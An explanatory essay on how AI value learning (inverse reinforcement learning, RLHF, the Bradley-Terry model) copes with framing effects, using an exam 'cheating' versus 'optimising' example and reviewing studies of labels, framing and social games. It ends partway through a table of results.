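# How Calling a Choice "Cheating" or "Optimising" Can Change a Person's Values, and What This Means for AI That Learns Them

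## How an AI learns what a person values, and why wording matters

Value learning means building an AI that works out what people value from their choices, answers or feedback, instead of having a programmer write the values in. It is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want them to. The AI learns from human judgements, and people often judge the same thing differently when it is described differently. A student who would never "cheat" may be happy to "optimise", even though both words can describe the same act. An AI that learns from this student gets conflicting answers about whether the act is acceptable, depending on which word the student hears. If the student then keeps acting on the judgement that the wording prompted, the value that the AI was supposed to learn has changed too.

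Researchers turned to having AI learn values because writing them down by hand works badly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. Someone must define a good result in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple definition often leads to behaviour that meets the definition but isn't what people wanted. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* says that even small errors in such a definition can have bad results, whereas machine learning is good at finding the right hypothesis among a vast number of candidates, provided it has data.

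In most proposals, the AI learns a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that "value" in this field can mean an estimate of future reward or, in the everyday sense, a moral or ethical principle, and that papers do not always distinguish the two. We use "value" in the everyday sense below.

### Inferring values from behaviour

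In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program is given a reward function and learns how to behave by trying actions and shifting towards those that bring more reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour of someone who acts optimally and tries to recover the reward function behind it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out this problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

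The learner first records what a person does in each situation. It also needs a model of which actions were open to the person and where each would have led. It then assumes that the person chose well by their own standards, and searches for a reward function under which the recorded behaviour would have been the best available. It can use that function to plan, including in situations where it never observed the person.

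Suppose a student spends every evening on past exam papers and never opens the textbook. A reward function that counts only marks fits this behaviour if past papers are the quickest way to earn them. A function that counts only the pleasure of solving puzzles also fits, as does one that gives every outcome the same reward, since no behaviour is then better than any other. Ng and Russell therefore begin by describing the whole set of reward functions that fit, and later researchers proved how little behaviour alone narrows that set.

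Much of the work on this method is meant only to produce imitation, which at best yields an AI as good as the person it copies. In ambitious value learning, the goal is to infer what people care about, so that the AI can serve those aims better than they could themselves. This requires some account of people's mistakes, so that the AI doesn't treat their errors as aims. A choice that depends on a single word is hard to classify, because it could be a mistake or could reflect the person's values.

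### Learning from comparisons

Judging is often easier than showing. Hardly anyone could steer a many-jointed simulated robot through a backflip, but most people can say which of two attempts looked more like one. Christiano and colleagues built their method on this, with three processes running side by side:

1. The agent acts, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more of the reward that the current estimate predicts.
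2. The software cuts pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from that behaviour and sends them to a person. The person picks the better clip, marks the two as equal, or says that they cannot compare them.
3. A neural network revises its estimate of the reward function to fit all the verdicts so far, and the agent starts to pursue the new estimate.

The contractors typically took three to five seconds to judge a pair. They gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach it the backflip. Before they started, they read a description of the task that was one or two sentences long. Wording was therefore part of the procedure, although the learner received only the contractors' judgments.

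The method is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and developers of language models use it with text instead of clips. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe the standard sequence in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. Annotators compare two responses to a prompt. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developers then tune the language model to score highly with the reward model. This method assumes that each annotator has a preference about the response, that the task captures it, and that pooling the answers recovers the truth when annotators disagree. Lambert notes that writers on RLHF seldom mention inverse reinforcement learning, although the two are closely related. Both use what a person did to infer a reward function that nobody can observe.

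### The choice formula

To reason backwards, the learner needs a rule that connects the hidden numbers to the visible choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes as the basis of the most common way to train a reward model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

P(A over B) is the probability that a person who has to choose between A and B picks A. u is the reward function, which gives the options the numbers u(A) and u(B). exp is the exponential function, which raises the constant e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets. When u(A) and u(B) are equal, the exponential is 1 and the probability is one half. If A is one point ahead, the person picks A about 73% of the time, and if A is three points ahead, about 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the two numbers, so adding a hundred points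 to both doesn't change it.

Christiano and colleagues remark that the difference in reward between two clips predicts how often a person will prefer one to the other, just as the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that economists call the same formula the binary logit model.

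Training adjusts the learner's numbers to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the learner had given it. If the learner gave A a probability of 95% and the person picked A, the penalty is about 0.05. If the person picked B, the penalty is about 3, and the learner adjusts its numbers to reduce it. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make some errors even when the better option is obvious.

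The model's main attraction is that it makes training simple. It need not be taken as a theory of the mind, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the model "does not claim that human values are literally scalar or logistic".

### What the formula leaves out

The formula contains two options and a reward function, but no term for how the options are described. If an interviewer calls A cheating on Monday and optimising on Tuesday, u(A) stays the same, and so does the predicted probability of choosing A. The formula leaves out the frame, which is the way an option is presented, including its wording, its category and the questions around it.

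*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions behind the model: preferences are never circular, a single score for each option determines them, only differences in score matter, and one comparison doesn't affect another. The guide adds that real data often violate these assumptions. The second assumption also implies one that isn't listed, that preferences don't depend on how an option is described, because the option's score alone determines them.

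Suppose a person rejects option A ten times when it is called cheating and accepts it ten times when it is called optimising. The learner's data include all twenty choices but not the names. The best fit gives A and its alternative equal values, with a probability of one half for each. This implies that the person is indifferent, although they were not indifferent on any of the twenty occasions. The data would look the same if they came from two people who disagreed. The training labels also record only which option won, not the reasons for the choice, and *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) counts this omission among the model's basic failings.

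A language model's options are texts, and the reward model takes both the prompt and the response as input, so a reworded response counts as a new option with its own score. That input normally excludes the instructions to the annotators and the question printed above the two responses. Nothing in the formula indicates when two texts describe the same act.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested how much the wording of a question affects people's answers. They taught people the scoring rules of a small delivery game and then showed them pairs of routes. They asked one group which route they preferred, a second which route had "better immediate outcomes", and a third which route reflected "better decision-making". The second group leaned more towards the route that collected more points on the stretch they saw. The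 third group also moved in the expected direction, but by so little that it could have been chance. Each group had only nine people, and the researchers call the effect small.

They also assume that the wording changed only how people used their underlying reward function to answer, not the function itself. That is reasonable in the game, since the experimenters had just taught everyone what the points were. Outside a game, nobody gives people their values beforehand, so a different answer may come from a different value.

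The effect can be much larger when the item being judged is itself reworded. Ghafouri and colleagues used a dataset in which people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, and selected three pairs of prompts that they judged to be equivalent in meaning. The same person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in about 71% of cases, but more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls, and 0 to a more technical-sounding request for much the same thing. Three pairs is a small sample, and wording may not explain the whole gap between the reactor ratings, because the two requests differ slightly in content.

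Defenders of the standard method can reply that a better model of noise would account for all this, for instance one with separate settings for each annotator. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist, but object that they don't distinguish answers that contain no information about values from answers that contain some as long as the frame stays fixed. The objection seems right for moral labels in particular. Random errors cancel out over many answers, but if "cheating" pushes nearly everyone the same way, collecting more answers under that word only makes the learner more confident in the result.

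### The exam example

People have the most freedom to choose a word when the practice is new. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, recalls that American law once gave landowners control of everything above their land, with no upper limit. Aeroplanes then raised the question of whether flying over a farm was trespass. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Sotala argues that a learner that had stored the old preference without the reasons for it could never have worked out the new answer. Such a learner also has no model of how values change.

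The exam example is an invented case of the same kind, and it is an illustration rather than evidence because nobody has run it as an experiment. A student preparing for an exam can use software that predicts the likely questions from past papers, a practice no rule mentions. In one version an adviser calls this cheating, and the student refuses to use the software. In the other the adviser calls it optimising, and the student agrees. Everything else is the same, including the software's effect on the student's marks. Some weeks later a friend asks the student about paying a tutor who is good at guessing exam questions. The student who heard "cheating" disapproves, while the one who heard "optimising" sees nothing wrong with it.

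Let A be revising with the software and B be revising without it. The first version is then evidence that u(A) is lower than u(B), and the second version is evidence that u(A) is higher, even though A and B are the same in both versions.

An adviser who says "cheating" may know how examiners regard the practice, or that someone got into trouble for it last year. The student's refusal could then be a sensible response to that information, without any change in the student's values. If the student learned nothing about the software or the exam from the word, the question of whether it changed a value becomes more pressing. Perhaps the student cared about honesty and marks all along, and the adviser only settled which of the two was at stake. Perhaps the student came to care about something new. Or there may have been no settled value to change. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argues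 in *Our values are underdefined, changeable and manipulable* that asking for people's "real" values in such cases is the wrong question.

The student's verdict on the tutor suggests that the change lasted, but a student who only wanted to look consistent would have given the same verdict.

It is unclear which answer the AI should learn. The AI will steer the student away from the software if it learns from the first version and recommend the software if it learns from the second, and it will fit its data perfectly in both cases. Pooling the data gives the indifference found in the earlier calculation, which is wrong about the student in either version. The AI could ask the student directly, but it would have to call the practice something, and the name it chose could change the answer.

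## What the word "cheating" adds to the facts

Suppose the software correctly predicts seven of the ten questions in the student's exam. An adviser could say that it got seven right or that it missed three. These wordings are logically equivalent, since each is true whenever the other is. An adviser could also change the emphasis by mentioning either the evenings the student will save or the chapters the student will never read. Both remarks may be true, but neither follows from the other. An adviser who calls the practice "cheating" also puts it in a moral category, a class such as theft or fair play that implies a judgement.

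Each of these frames can change the student's choice, but some add more to the facts than others. Equivalent wordings seem to add nothing, so psychologists have often used them to test whether description alone can change a choice.

### Equivalent wordings and the disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked 152 students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people. Program A would save 200 of them. Program B had a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% chose A. Another 155 students read the same story with the outcomes described as deaths. Under Program C, 400 people would die. Under Program D, there was a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that all 600 would. Only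 22% chose C, although it is the same program as A, because 400 people die if 200 of the 600 survive.

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some starting point, and that each further life makes less difference than the one before. Square roots can roughly illustrate this. If the value of saving 200 people is the square root of 200, the certain program scores about 14. A one-third chance of saving 600 scores only about 8, so the certain program seems better. When the outcomes are described as deaths, the square root measures how bad they are. The 400 certain deaths score 20, while a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths scores about 16, so the gamble seems less bad. The wording changes the starting point, so the same attitude to numbers produces opposite choices.

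Later researchers have mostly found a smaller effect. Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, reports that when 36 teams repeated the experiment, the effect was between 53% and 67% of its original size. Gaines gave 1,000 Americans a COVID version in the autumn of 2020 and found a gap of only about five percentage points, which could have been chance. That version repeated the total in the gains wording ("200 of those 600"), which made it easier to see that the options were the same in both wordings. Most other researchers who tried the problem during the pandemic did find the effect. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, also found it among 1,697 American adults, who each made four such choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire.

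The psychologist David Mandel doubts that the two wordings mean the same thing to readers. He gave people a similar problem and asked how they understood the number in the certain option. Of those asked, 64% took it to mean "at least" that many, and only 30% took it to mean "exactly". If A saves at least 200 people and C kills at least 400, A is the better program, so preferring it is sensible. When Mandel added the word "exactly" to the programs, the gap between the two versions halved, but only about 38 people read each version, so the drop could have been chance. Simmons and Nelson (2013) repeated this in *Exactly* with about 98 people per version and found a strong effect despite the added word. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn found the same among students.

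DeKay removed the ambiguity in another way, by telling people both how many would be saved and how many would not for every outcome. A gap of 10 points remained, down from about 24.

| Study and wording | Chose the certain option, gains wording | Chose the certain option, losses wording |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman, original | 72% | 22% |
| Mandel, original | 58% | 26% |
| Mandel, with "exactly" | 59% | 43% |
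| Simonsohn's classes, with "exactly" | 63% | 25% |
| DeKay, standard (four topics) | 76% | 53% |
| DeKay, both halves stated (four topics) | 75% | 65% |

Incomplete descriptions therefore seem to account for a good part of the effect, at least in DeKay's data. The remaining effect is small, but it poses a difficulty for a value learner because it occurs even when the descriptions are complete.

### What a listener learns from the choice of words

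Speakers don't pick their words at random, so a listener can learn something from the wording even when the alternatives are logically equivalent. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, therefore set a stricter standard, under which two frames are information equivalent only if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from which one the speaker used.

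Many everyday wordings fail this test. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cup with water up to the halfway mark. People are more likely to call it "half empty" if it was full before, so a listener who hears "half empty" has some reason to think the cup has lost water. In another experiment, people playing research managers gave a bigger budget to a team with 30 successes in 50 projects than to a team with 20 failures in 50. Sher and McKenzie then asked people to describe a team to a manager. Those who had read about an impressive team were more likely to mention its successes than those who had read about a weak one, so the managers were right to treat the wording as a recommendation.

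People who are good at this kind of inference are also easier to influence with it. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, had Americans read a report that girls do as well as boys at maths, or that boys do as well as girls. The sentence "girls do as well as boys" makes boys the standard, and more readers of that version said afterwards that boys are naturally better at maths. Readers who scored well on a separate test of implied meanings were more likely to favour whichever group was the standard. The effect was weaker among readers who cited the comparison as a reason for their answer. Holmes and colleagues think these readers noticed the stereotype and discounted it.

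Leakage doesn't explain everything. In the disease problem, both programs are described with the same wording, so it is hard to see how the wording could imply a recommendation for one of them, and McKenzie and colleagues accept that nobody has shown that it does. In the exam example, though, leakage is a serious possibility, and it can be tested. Suppose the student knows that the adviser tossed a coin to decide between "cheating" and "optimising". The student then can't infer anything from the word about what the adviser thinks or knows. If the word still changes the student's choice, something other than leakage must explain the change.

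A change of emphasis can affect people's motivation even when nobody else is describing the choice to them. In *Valence & Normativity*, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about how the brain produces motives, gives the example of someone who can think of a trip to the gym as keeping a New Year's resolution or as spending an hour in a loud, cold and smelly room. The first thought may get them out of the door and the second may keep them at home, even though they know both things the whole time.

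The word "cheating" also draws the student's attention to other students and the rules. But it is an accusation that may be false, whereas a remark about saved evenings leaves the student little to dispute.

### Thick concepts

Philosophers call concepts "thick" if people use them to describe and evaluate at once, as with "cruel", "courageous" and "selfish". Thin concepts, such as "good" and "wrong", carry a verdict but very little description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* points out that a bad act is selfish only if the person gave themselves some priority over others.

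The term "thick concept" comes from Bernard Williams's *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). Williams held that thick concepts are both "guided by the world" and "action-guiding": the facts determine whether one applies, and if it does, this often gives someone a reason to act. Bergqvist (2018), in *Moral Perception, Thick Concepts and Perspectivalism*, suggests that the "often" is needed because, on Williams's view, a thick concept may give reasons only to people who share the outlook behind it. A student who regards exams as an empty ritual might agree that what they are doing is cheating and still see no reason to stop.

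"Cheating" is a thick concept in Williams's sense. A person who calls an act cheating both claims that somebody broke a rule or took an unfair advantage and condemns the act. "Optimising" is far thinner, since it implies only that the method serves a goal well, and perhaps conveys slight approval of its efficiency.

The two advisers therefore don't contradict each other. A student who copies a neighbour's answers may be both cheating and optimising their marks. The adviser who says "cheating" is calling the software unfair, while the adviser who says "optimising" hasn't addressed whether it is fair. An AI learning from them would misread both words if it treated them as opposite ends of one scale.

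### Can the description be separated from the judgement?

If the description and the judgement in a thick concept can be separated, an AI could keep only the description in "cheating" and find out how the person feels about each described fact. Philosophers disagree about whether this separation is possible. R. M. Hare thought it was. He held that adopting a set of concepts is separate from adopting a moral view, so a person could use "cheating" to sort acts and still decide independently whether to condemn them.

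Philippa Foot argued that, for some words, accepting the description commits a person to the judgement. In her example, someone who grants that a remark causes offence by showing a lack of respect cannot consistently deny that it is rude, and calling it rude condemns it. Critics reply with words such as "lewd", whose built-in judgement they reject. By Foot's reasoning, anyone who grants that a dance is an overt sexual display must call it lewd and so think it bad in some way, yet many people accept the description and see nothing bad about the dance. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that Foot has an answer. A dried plum is a prune even if someone refuses to call it one, and perhaps the dance is lewd whatever the speaker is willing to say.

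A different argument against separation starts from how people extend a word to new cases. It relies on what Bergqvist calls the shapelessness of thick concepts, the idea that the acts falling under such a concept need not share anything a person could state without evaluating. If so, someone who didn't grasp the point of the word could memorise many examples and still go wrong on the next one. Iris Murdoch went further and thought that people who disagree morally may picture the whole situation differently, so that one side cannot see why the other applies the word where it does.

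On another view, the judgement comes from how people use the word, not from its meaning. People usually condemn what they call rude, but in the right setting they can call something rude without condemning it.

The word "cheating" gives some support to both sides. It can be used without condemnation, as when video-game players talk about cheat codes or dieters talk about cheat days. Where there is a rule, it is also easy to describe what happened without judging it. For example, the rule forbids notes in the exam room, and the student brought notes.

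The term "unfair advantage" already contains a judgement about fairness, because anyone applying it has to decide which advantages an exam ought to reward. Private lessons, a quiet bedroom, a good memory and an older sister who sat the exam last year all give a student something that others lack, but few people would call all of these unfair. Defining the term as "an advantage that others lack" therefore covers too much, while "an advantage that the rules forbid" leaves out every case for which nobody has written a rule.

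The facts and the judgement in "cheating" are fairly easy to separate where a rule exists and hard to separate where none does, and no rule mentions the student's software. Someone who thinks they can be separated even without a rule could reply that the pattern in how people use the word is merely long and complicated, and that a learner with enough examples could pick it up without sharing the judgement. That may be true of settled uses of the word, but the learner won't have enough examples when a practice is new and people have yet to decide what to call it.

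### How the label can change the evaluation

The student might infer facts from the word "cheating", such as the examiners' disapproval, and the adviser could then state those facts instead. If the student's reluctance disappears once the facts are clear, the word caused that reluctance through what the student inferred from it.

The word could also work through learned emotion. Byrnes uses "valence" for a number the brain assigns to each thought. A plan with positive valence tends to stay in mind and lead to action, while one with negative valence tends to give way to another thought. Concepts also have valences, which people learn from experience. As a simple model, Byrnes proposes that a thought's valence is roughly a weighted average of the valences of its parts, with weights that depend on what the person is paying attention to.

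Suppose "better marks" has a valence of +4 for the student, "a free evening" +2 and "cheating" −9. If the three count equally, the thought of using the software has an average valence of −1, and the student rejects the idea. Replacing "cheating" with "optimising", at +3, raises the average to +3, although the values of the marks and the free evening haven't changed.

Byrnes describes the valence of a concept as a learned shortcut rather than an assessment of anything in particular. The more a plan resembles things a person dislikes, the less likely it is to be something they want. A dislike of cheating is a good shortcut for a student who has met the word mainly in connection with stolen papers and copied essays, but it may not be useful for judging prediction software. The student may not notice the difference and may just see the software as a bit shabby, because, as Byrnes points out,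 people experience valence as a quality of the thing itself.

This is a theory about the brain, and the simple average has exceptions. For example, a person who hates traffic enjoys the thought of avoiding it. Byrnes rewrote the explanation of such cases in June 2026 and still describes some details as unsettled.

A label brings ideas with it as well as feelings. Armstrong calls the features and ideas that usually accompany a concept its "web of connotations". The web around "cheating" might include secrecy, lying, the fear of getting caught, and an honest classmate who loses a place. When a student runs a program on old exam papers, none of these has to be present, and the student doesn't have to believe that they are. The word may still influence the student just by bringing the honest classmate to mind.

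Armstrong has proposed that a value learner should group preferences that involve concepts with similar webs, and then generalise from the group. This makes the choice of label more important, because the learner would group the software with smuggled notes if using it is called "cheating", but with flash cards and revision timetables if it is called "optimising". It would then generalise quite differently from each group.

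The label can also affect the student's self-image. Few students want to think of themselves as cheats, but some would be happy to be called optimisers. The word "cheating" can therefore change what the choice means to the student, even if it changes nothing about the exam. Refusing may become attractive in its own right, as proof of being an honest person.

### A model of motivating properties

Franz Dietrich and Christian List, who work on the theory of rational choice, set out a model in *Where Do Preferences Come From?* (2013) that helps to locate these effects. In their model an option is a bundle of properties. Only some properties motivate a person in a given context, and the person compares options by those alone:

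x is at least as good as y in context C exactly when P(x) ∩ M(C) ≥ P(y) ∩ M(C)

P(x) is the set of properties that option x has. M(C) is the set of properties that motivate the person in context C. The sign ∩ means the properties that are in both sets. The sign ≥ means the person's weighing relation, which ranks sets of properties and stays the same in every context.

In the exam example, let A be revising with the software and B be revising without it. Suppose A has three relevant properties: better marks, time saved, and an advantage that other students lack. B has none of them. Suppose also that the student prefers having better marks and time saved to having none of the three, but prefers having none to having a bundle that includes the advantage.

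When the adviser says "optimising", marks and time motivate the student, and the advantage over others doesn't come to mind. A offers both and B offers neither, so the student prefers A. When the adviser says "cheating", the advantage also motivates the student. The student ranks the three properties together below having none of them, and so prefers B. The software's properties and the student's way of weighing them are the same in both versions, and only M differs.

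The model also helps distinguish other possible explanations. If the student infers from "cheating" that the examiners forbid the software, the word has changed P, the properties the student believes A has. If the student comes to mind unfairness more, the weighing relation has changed, which Dietrich and List's model doesn't allow. A learner that sees only the student's choice cannot tell whether M, P or the weighing relation changed. Giving A one fixed number, as the standard formula does, in effect assumes that M never changes.

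In later work, Dietrich and List also let people care about the context itself. For example, a student might want to avoid doing what a respected adviser has just condemned. "Condemned by my adviser" is then a property that A has in one version but not the other, so the student no longer faces the same choice in both.

The model's weakness is that nobody can observe M directly. If a researcher may pick a new set of motivating properties for each wording, almost any pair of answers will fit the model. The explanation is useful only with separate evidence about what the student had in mind, such as the reasons the student gives when asked.

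### Experiments on labels

In *Controlling the narrative*, Walker, Turpin and colleagues (2021) asked more than 1,900 Americans to evaluate actions described in agreeable or disagreeable terms, such as "enhanced interrogation" or "torture". People judged the actions more favourably under the agreeable term. When the researchers added a detailed description of what the person in the story had done, the effect became smaller but did not vanish.

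That result suggests that the labels worked partly by changing what people inferred about the facts. People who know only that somebody used "enhanced interrogation" have to imagine what was done, and they probably imagine something milder than torture. Giving them the details corrects this. The remaining effect could come from emotion, association or self-image, but some of it may still be inference, because even a detailed description leaves some facts for the reader to fill in.

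The participants also considered both kinds of description largely truthful, and they thought better of speakers who used them than of liars. So an adviser could push the student in either direction with little risk to the adviser's reputation.

In *Attitudes Toward Cognitive Enhancement*, Conrad, Humphries and Chatterjee (2019) studied a case closer to the exam example. They surveyed more than 3,700 Americans about people who took drugs to improve their thinking, comparing the drugs either to fuel or to steroids, which bring to mind banned athletes. Participants were more willing to accept other people's use of the drugs after the fuel comparison. They were also more accepting of use by employees than by students or athletes. This fits the idea that people object to the unfair advantage, since students and athletes compete under rules.

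However, the comparison made no difference to what participants thought about taking the drugs themselves. This counts against a simple reading of the exam example, in which the adviser's label changes how the student sees their own conduct. Perhaps people have firmer opinions about what they put into their own bodies than about what strangers do. A metaphor is also weaker than an accusation, and neither study used the word "cheating" for a practice without rules.

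Both studies recorded judgements of described cases, and respondents had nothing at stake in their answers. Other researchers have tested what people do by having them play the same game for money, with the game given different names.

### Can it be rational to value one thing in two ways?

Tversky and Kahneman compare a change of frame to a change of viewpoint. Which of two mountains looks taller may depend on where an observer stands, but one of them is taller, and a good observer allows for the viewpoint. By this analogy, a student who accepts the software under one name and rejects it under another has made at least one mistake.

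In *Against extensionality*, the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez (2022) argues that a person can sometimes know that two descriptions fit one outcome, value it differently under each, and be perfectly rational. This conflicts with a principle that almost all decision theorists accept, that how people describe an outcome should not affect how they value it. He agrees, though, that people in the classic experiments usually fail to notice that the options are the same, and that they tend to back down when someone points it out.

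His main example is Agamemnon, in the play by Aeschylus. The Greek fleet cannot sail for Troy unless Agamemnon sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis. He prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, and he prefers failing them to murdering his daughter. Yet he knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical. They would form a circle if Agamemnon valued the act itself, apart from any description, but according to Bermúdez nobody ever does that. People choose between outcomes under some description, and each description brings out a different reason and emotion. When a situation has several sides, it can be right to respond to more than one of them.

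The student could be in the same position, on a smaller scale. They would rather make the most of an evening than revise without the software, and would rather revise without the software than cheat. But they also know that making the most of the evening might be cheating.

Weisel and Zultan (2022), in *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives*, object that Bermúdez confuses preferences between outcomes with preferences between aspects of outcomes. It is not odd for Agamemnon to like one aspect of the sacrifice and hate another, and he still has to weigh them and decide. Another reply is that his preferences hold only when other things are equal. He would rather obey Artemis than fail the fleet if he lost nothing else by obeying her.

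The objection seems right about the decision itself, but less damaging to Bermúdez's account of how a person reaches it. Agamemnon cannot both kill Iphigenia and spare her, and his two preferences don't settle which he should do. But a king who saw only the will of Artemis would have understood his situation less well than one who saw both descriptions, even if he found the choice easier. McKenzie and colleagues similarly think that people often endorse two ways of evaluating their options and have no principle for deciding between them, as with Sartre's student, who felt bound both to fight the Nazis and to stay with his mother. They add that it would take much work to show that any particular framing effect arises this way.

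They also have some evidence that people sometimes stand by giving different answers to the same problem. They gave participants both versions of the disease problem, and about 20% of those who passed a comprehension check switched between the certain and the risky program. The researchers then showed the versions side by side, explained that only the wording differed, and asked how reasonable it was to answer them differently, on a scale from −3 to 3. Those who had switched rated it 1.3 on average, and the others 0.1.

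Bermúdez's defence covers only people who have considered both descriptions, such as a student who has thought about using the software as both cheating and optimising and still feels torn. In the exam example, the student hears one word from one adviser and may never consider the other. The defence therefore doesn't cover a student who refuses because "cheating" was the only word they heard.

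## Changed values or changed beliefs

An adviser who says "cheating" can put the student off the software in two ways. The student's beliefs may change, so that they now expect something different from using it, such as a penalty from the examiners. Or the student may expect the same results as before but like them less, which is a change of value.

The usual formula for the worth of an option keeps beliefs and values apart:

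EU(A) = Σ p(o | A) × u(o)

EU(A) is the expected utility of option A. The term p(o | A) is how likely the person thinks outcome o is if they choose A, and u(o) is how good they consider that outcome. Σ means adding up p(o | A) × u(o) for all possible outcomes. A change of belief alters p, and a change of value alters u.

Suppose better marks are worth +10 to the student, a penalty is worth −40, and revising without the software is worth 0. If the student puts the chance of a penalty at 5%, using the software is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 40 = 7.5, so the student uses it. If the word "cheating" raises that estimate to 40%, the total falls to −10 and the student refuses. If the estimate stays at 5% but marks earned this way are now worth −5, the total is about −7 and the student also refuses, so the refusal alone doesn't show whether the student's beliefs or values changed.

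A label can also change a person's beliefs about what others approve of. A student who has always wanted classmates' respect may infer from the word "cheating" that they look down on a practice, and may refuse to do it for that reason. The student's values have not changed, even if the refusal feels like a moral one.

To find out whether a person's values or beliefs have changed, an experimenter has to vary the word while keeping the person's expectations fixed. The experimenter can do this by showing people what will happen, or by choosing a decision in which the expectation doesn't matter. A weaker method is to ask people what they expect and compare those who give the same answer. If the word still changes their choices, that expectation isn't the reason, but some other belief might be.

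### The Wall Street Game and the Community Game

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one common version, both get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

In *The Name of the Game* (2004), Liberman, Samuels and Ross ran a game over several rounds in which players could cooperate or defect, once with American college students and once with Israeli pilots and their instructors. Some players heard it called the "Wall Street Game" and others the "Community Game". Players cooperated far less in the Wall Street Game, and most of them ended up with fewer points, according to the *Aaron Wall Street Game Teaching Note* (2024), which the law school Mitchell Hamline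 produced for a classroom exercise. People who predicted the players' behaviour expected the name to matter much less than it did. Predictions based on players' reputations didn't identify who would cooperate.

The name could have made players greedier, but it could also have changed what they expected of each other. Suppose a player dislikes exploiting a cooperative partner, so that the 5 points for doing so feel like only 2. If p is the chance that the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 3p and defecting is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so the player does better by cooperating if p is above 50%. A name that lowers p from 60% to 40% would make this player switch from cooperating to defecting, even though their dislike of exploiting people hasn't changed.

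If the name changes the player's values instead, "Wall Street" might make exploitation feel like part of the game, so that the 5 points now feel like 4. Defecting is then worth 1 + 3p, which is more than the 3p from cooperating, whatever the player expects the other player to do.

The two explanations predict different choices when a player already knows that the partner has cooperated. If only beliefs had changed, the player would cooperate under either name, because 3 is more than 2. If "Wall Street" had changed the player's values, they would still defect under that name, because 4 is more than 3.

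In *Social Framing Effects*, Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2012) ran a test of this kind by calling a game either the "Community Game" or the "Stock Market Game" and otherwise describing it neutrally. When both players chose at the same time, people were more likely to cooperate in the Community Game. The difference vanished when the players moved one after the other, or when only one of them controlled their own move. Ellingsen and colleagues concluded that the name helps players coordinate by shaping what each expects of the other, and that it doesn't create a desire to cooperate. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) describes the accompanying model, in which the name changes players' beliefs about their opponent's altruism.

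This is good evidence that beliefs matter, but it doesn't rule out a change in values. A player who has just watched the other defect has little reason to cooperate whatever the game is called, so this information may hide a small effect of the name. The word "community" may also seem out of place when one player no longer controls their move, because only the other player is making a decision.

The names don't always work in the same direction. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) describes a repeated game in which people contributed more when it was called the Wall Street Game. This is easier to explain if the name is a clue to how others will behave, which different groups may read differently. It is hard to explain if "community" simply makes people kinder. The effect disappeared once the researchers controlled for what players expected of others and what they thought others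 expected of them. However, people who want to contribute may assume that others do too, so a change in their own wishes could show up in their stated expectations.

In *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023), Bernold, Gsottbauer and colleagues tried to separate the influence of preferences from that of beliefs in a series of public goods games, in which players decide how much to pay into a fund that benefits everyone. The frames had mixed effects, and both preferences and beliefs helped predict how much people cooperated.

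The student's decision can have the same structure as these games. If marks depend on how the rest of the class does, a student may be willing to use the software only if other students do. An adviser who calls it "cheating" implies that few others will use it, while one who calls it "optimising" suggests that many already do.

### Stealing, taking and giving

In a dictator game, one person decides how to divide some money and the other has no say. The dictator doesn't have to predict anyone's move, so a word that works only by changing such predictions should have no effect. Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues (2011) found in *Do people care about context?* that dictators behaved in much the same way whatever the social framing.

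Capraro and Vanzo (2019), in *The power of moral words*, used stronger words and got a different result. They recruited Americans online, who could either keep 50 cents or let another participant have it, but could not split it. The recipient's payment was real. One group chose between "steal from the other participant" and "don't steal from the other participant". Five other groups read the same instructions with "take", "demand", "give", "donate" or "boost" in place of "steal". After removing duplicate entries and people who failed questions about the payoffs, they had 567 participants.

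| Name of the option to keep the money | Let the other person have it |
|---|---|
| "Steal" | 29.5% |
| "Take" | about 15% |
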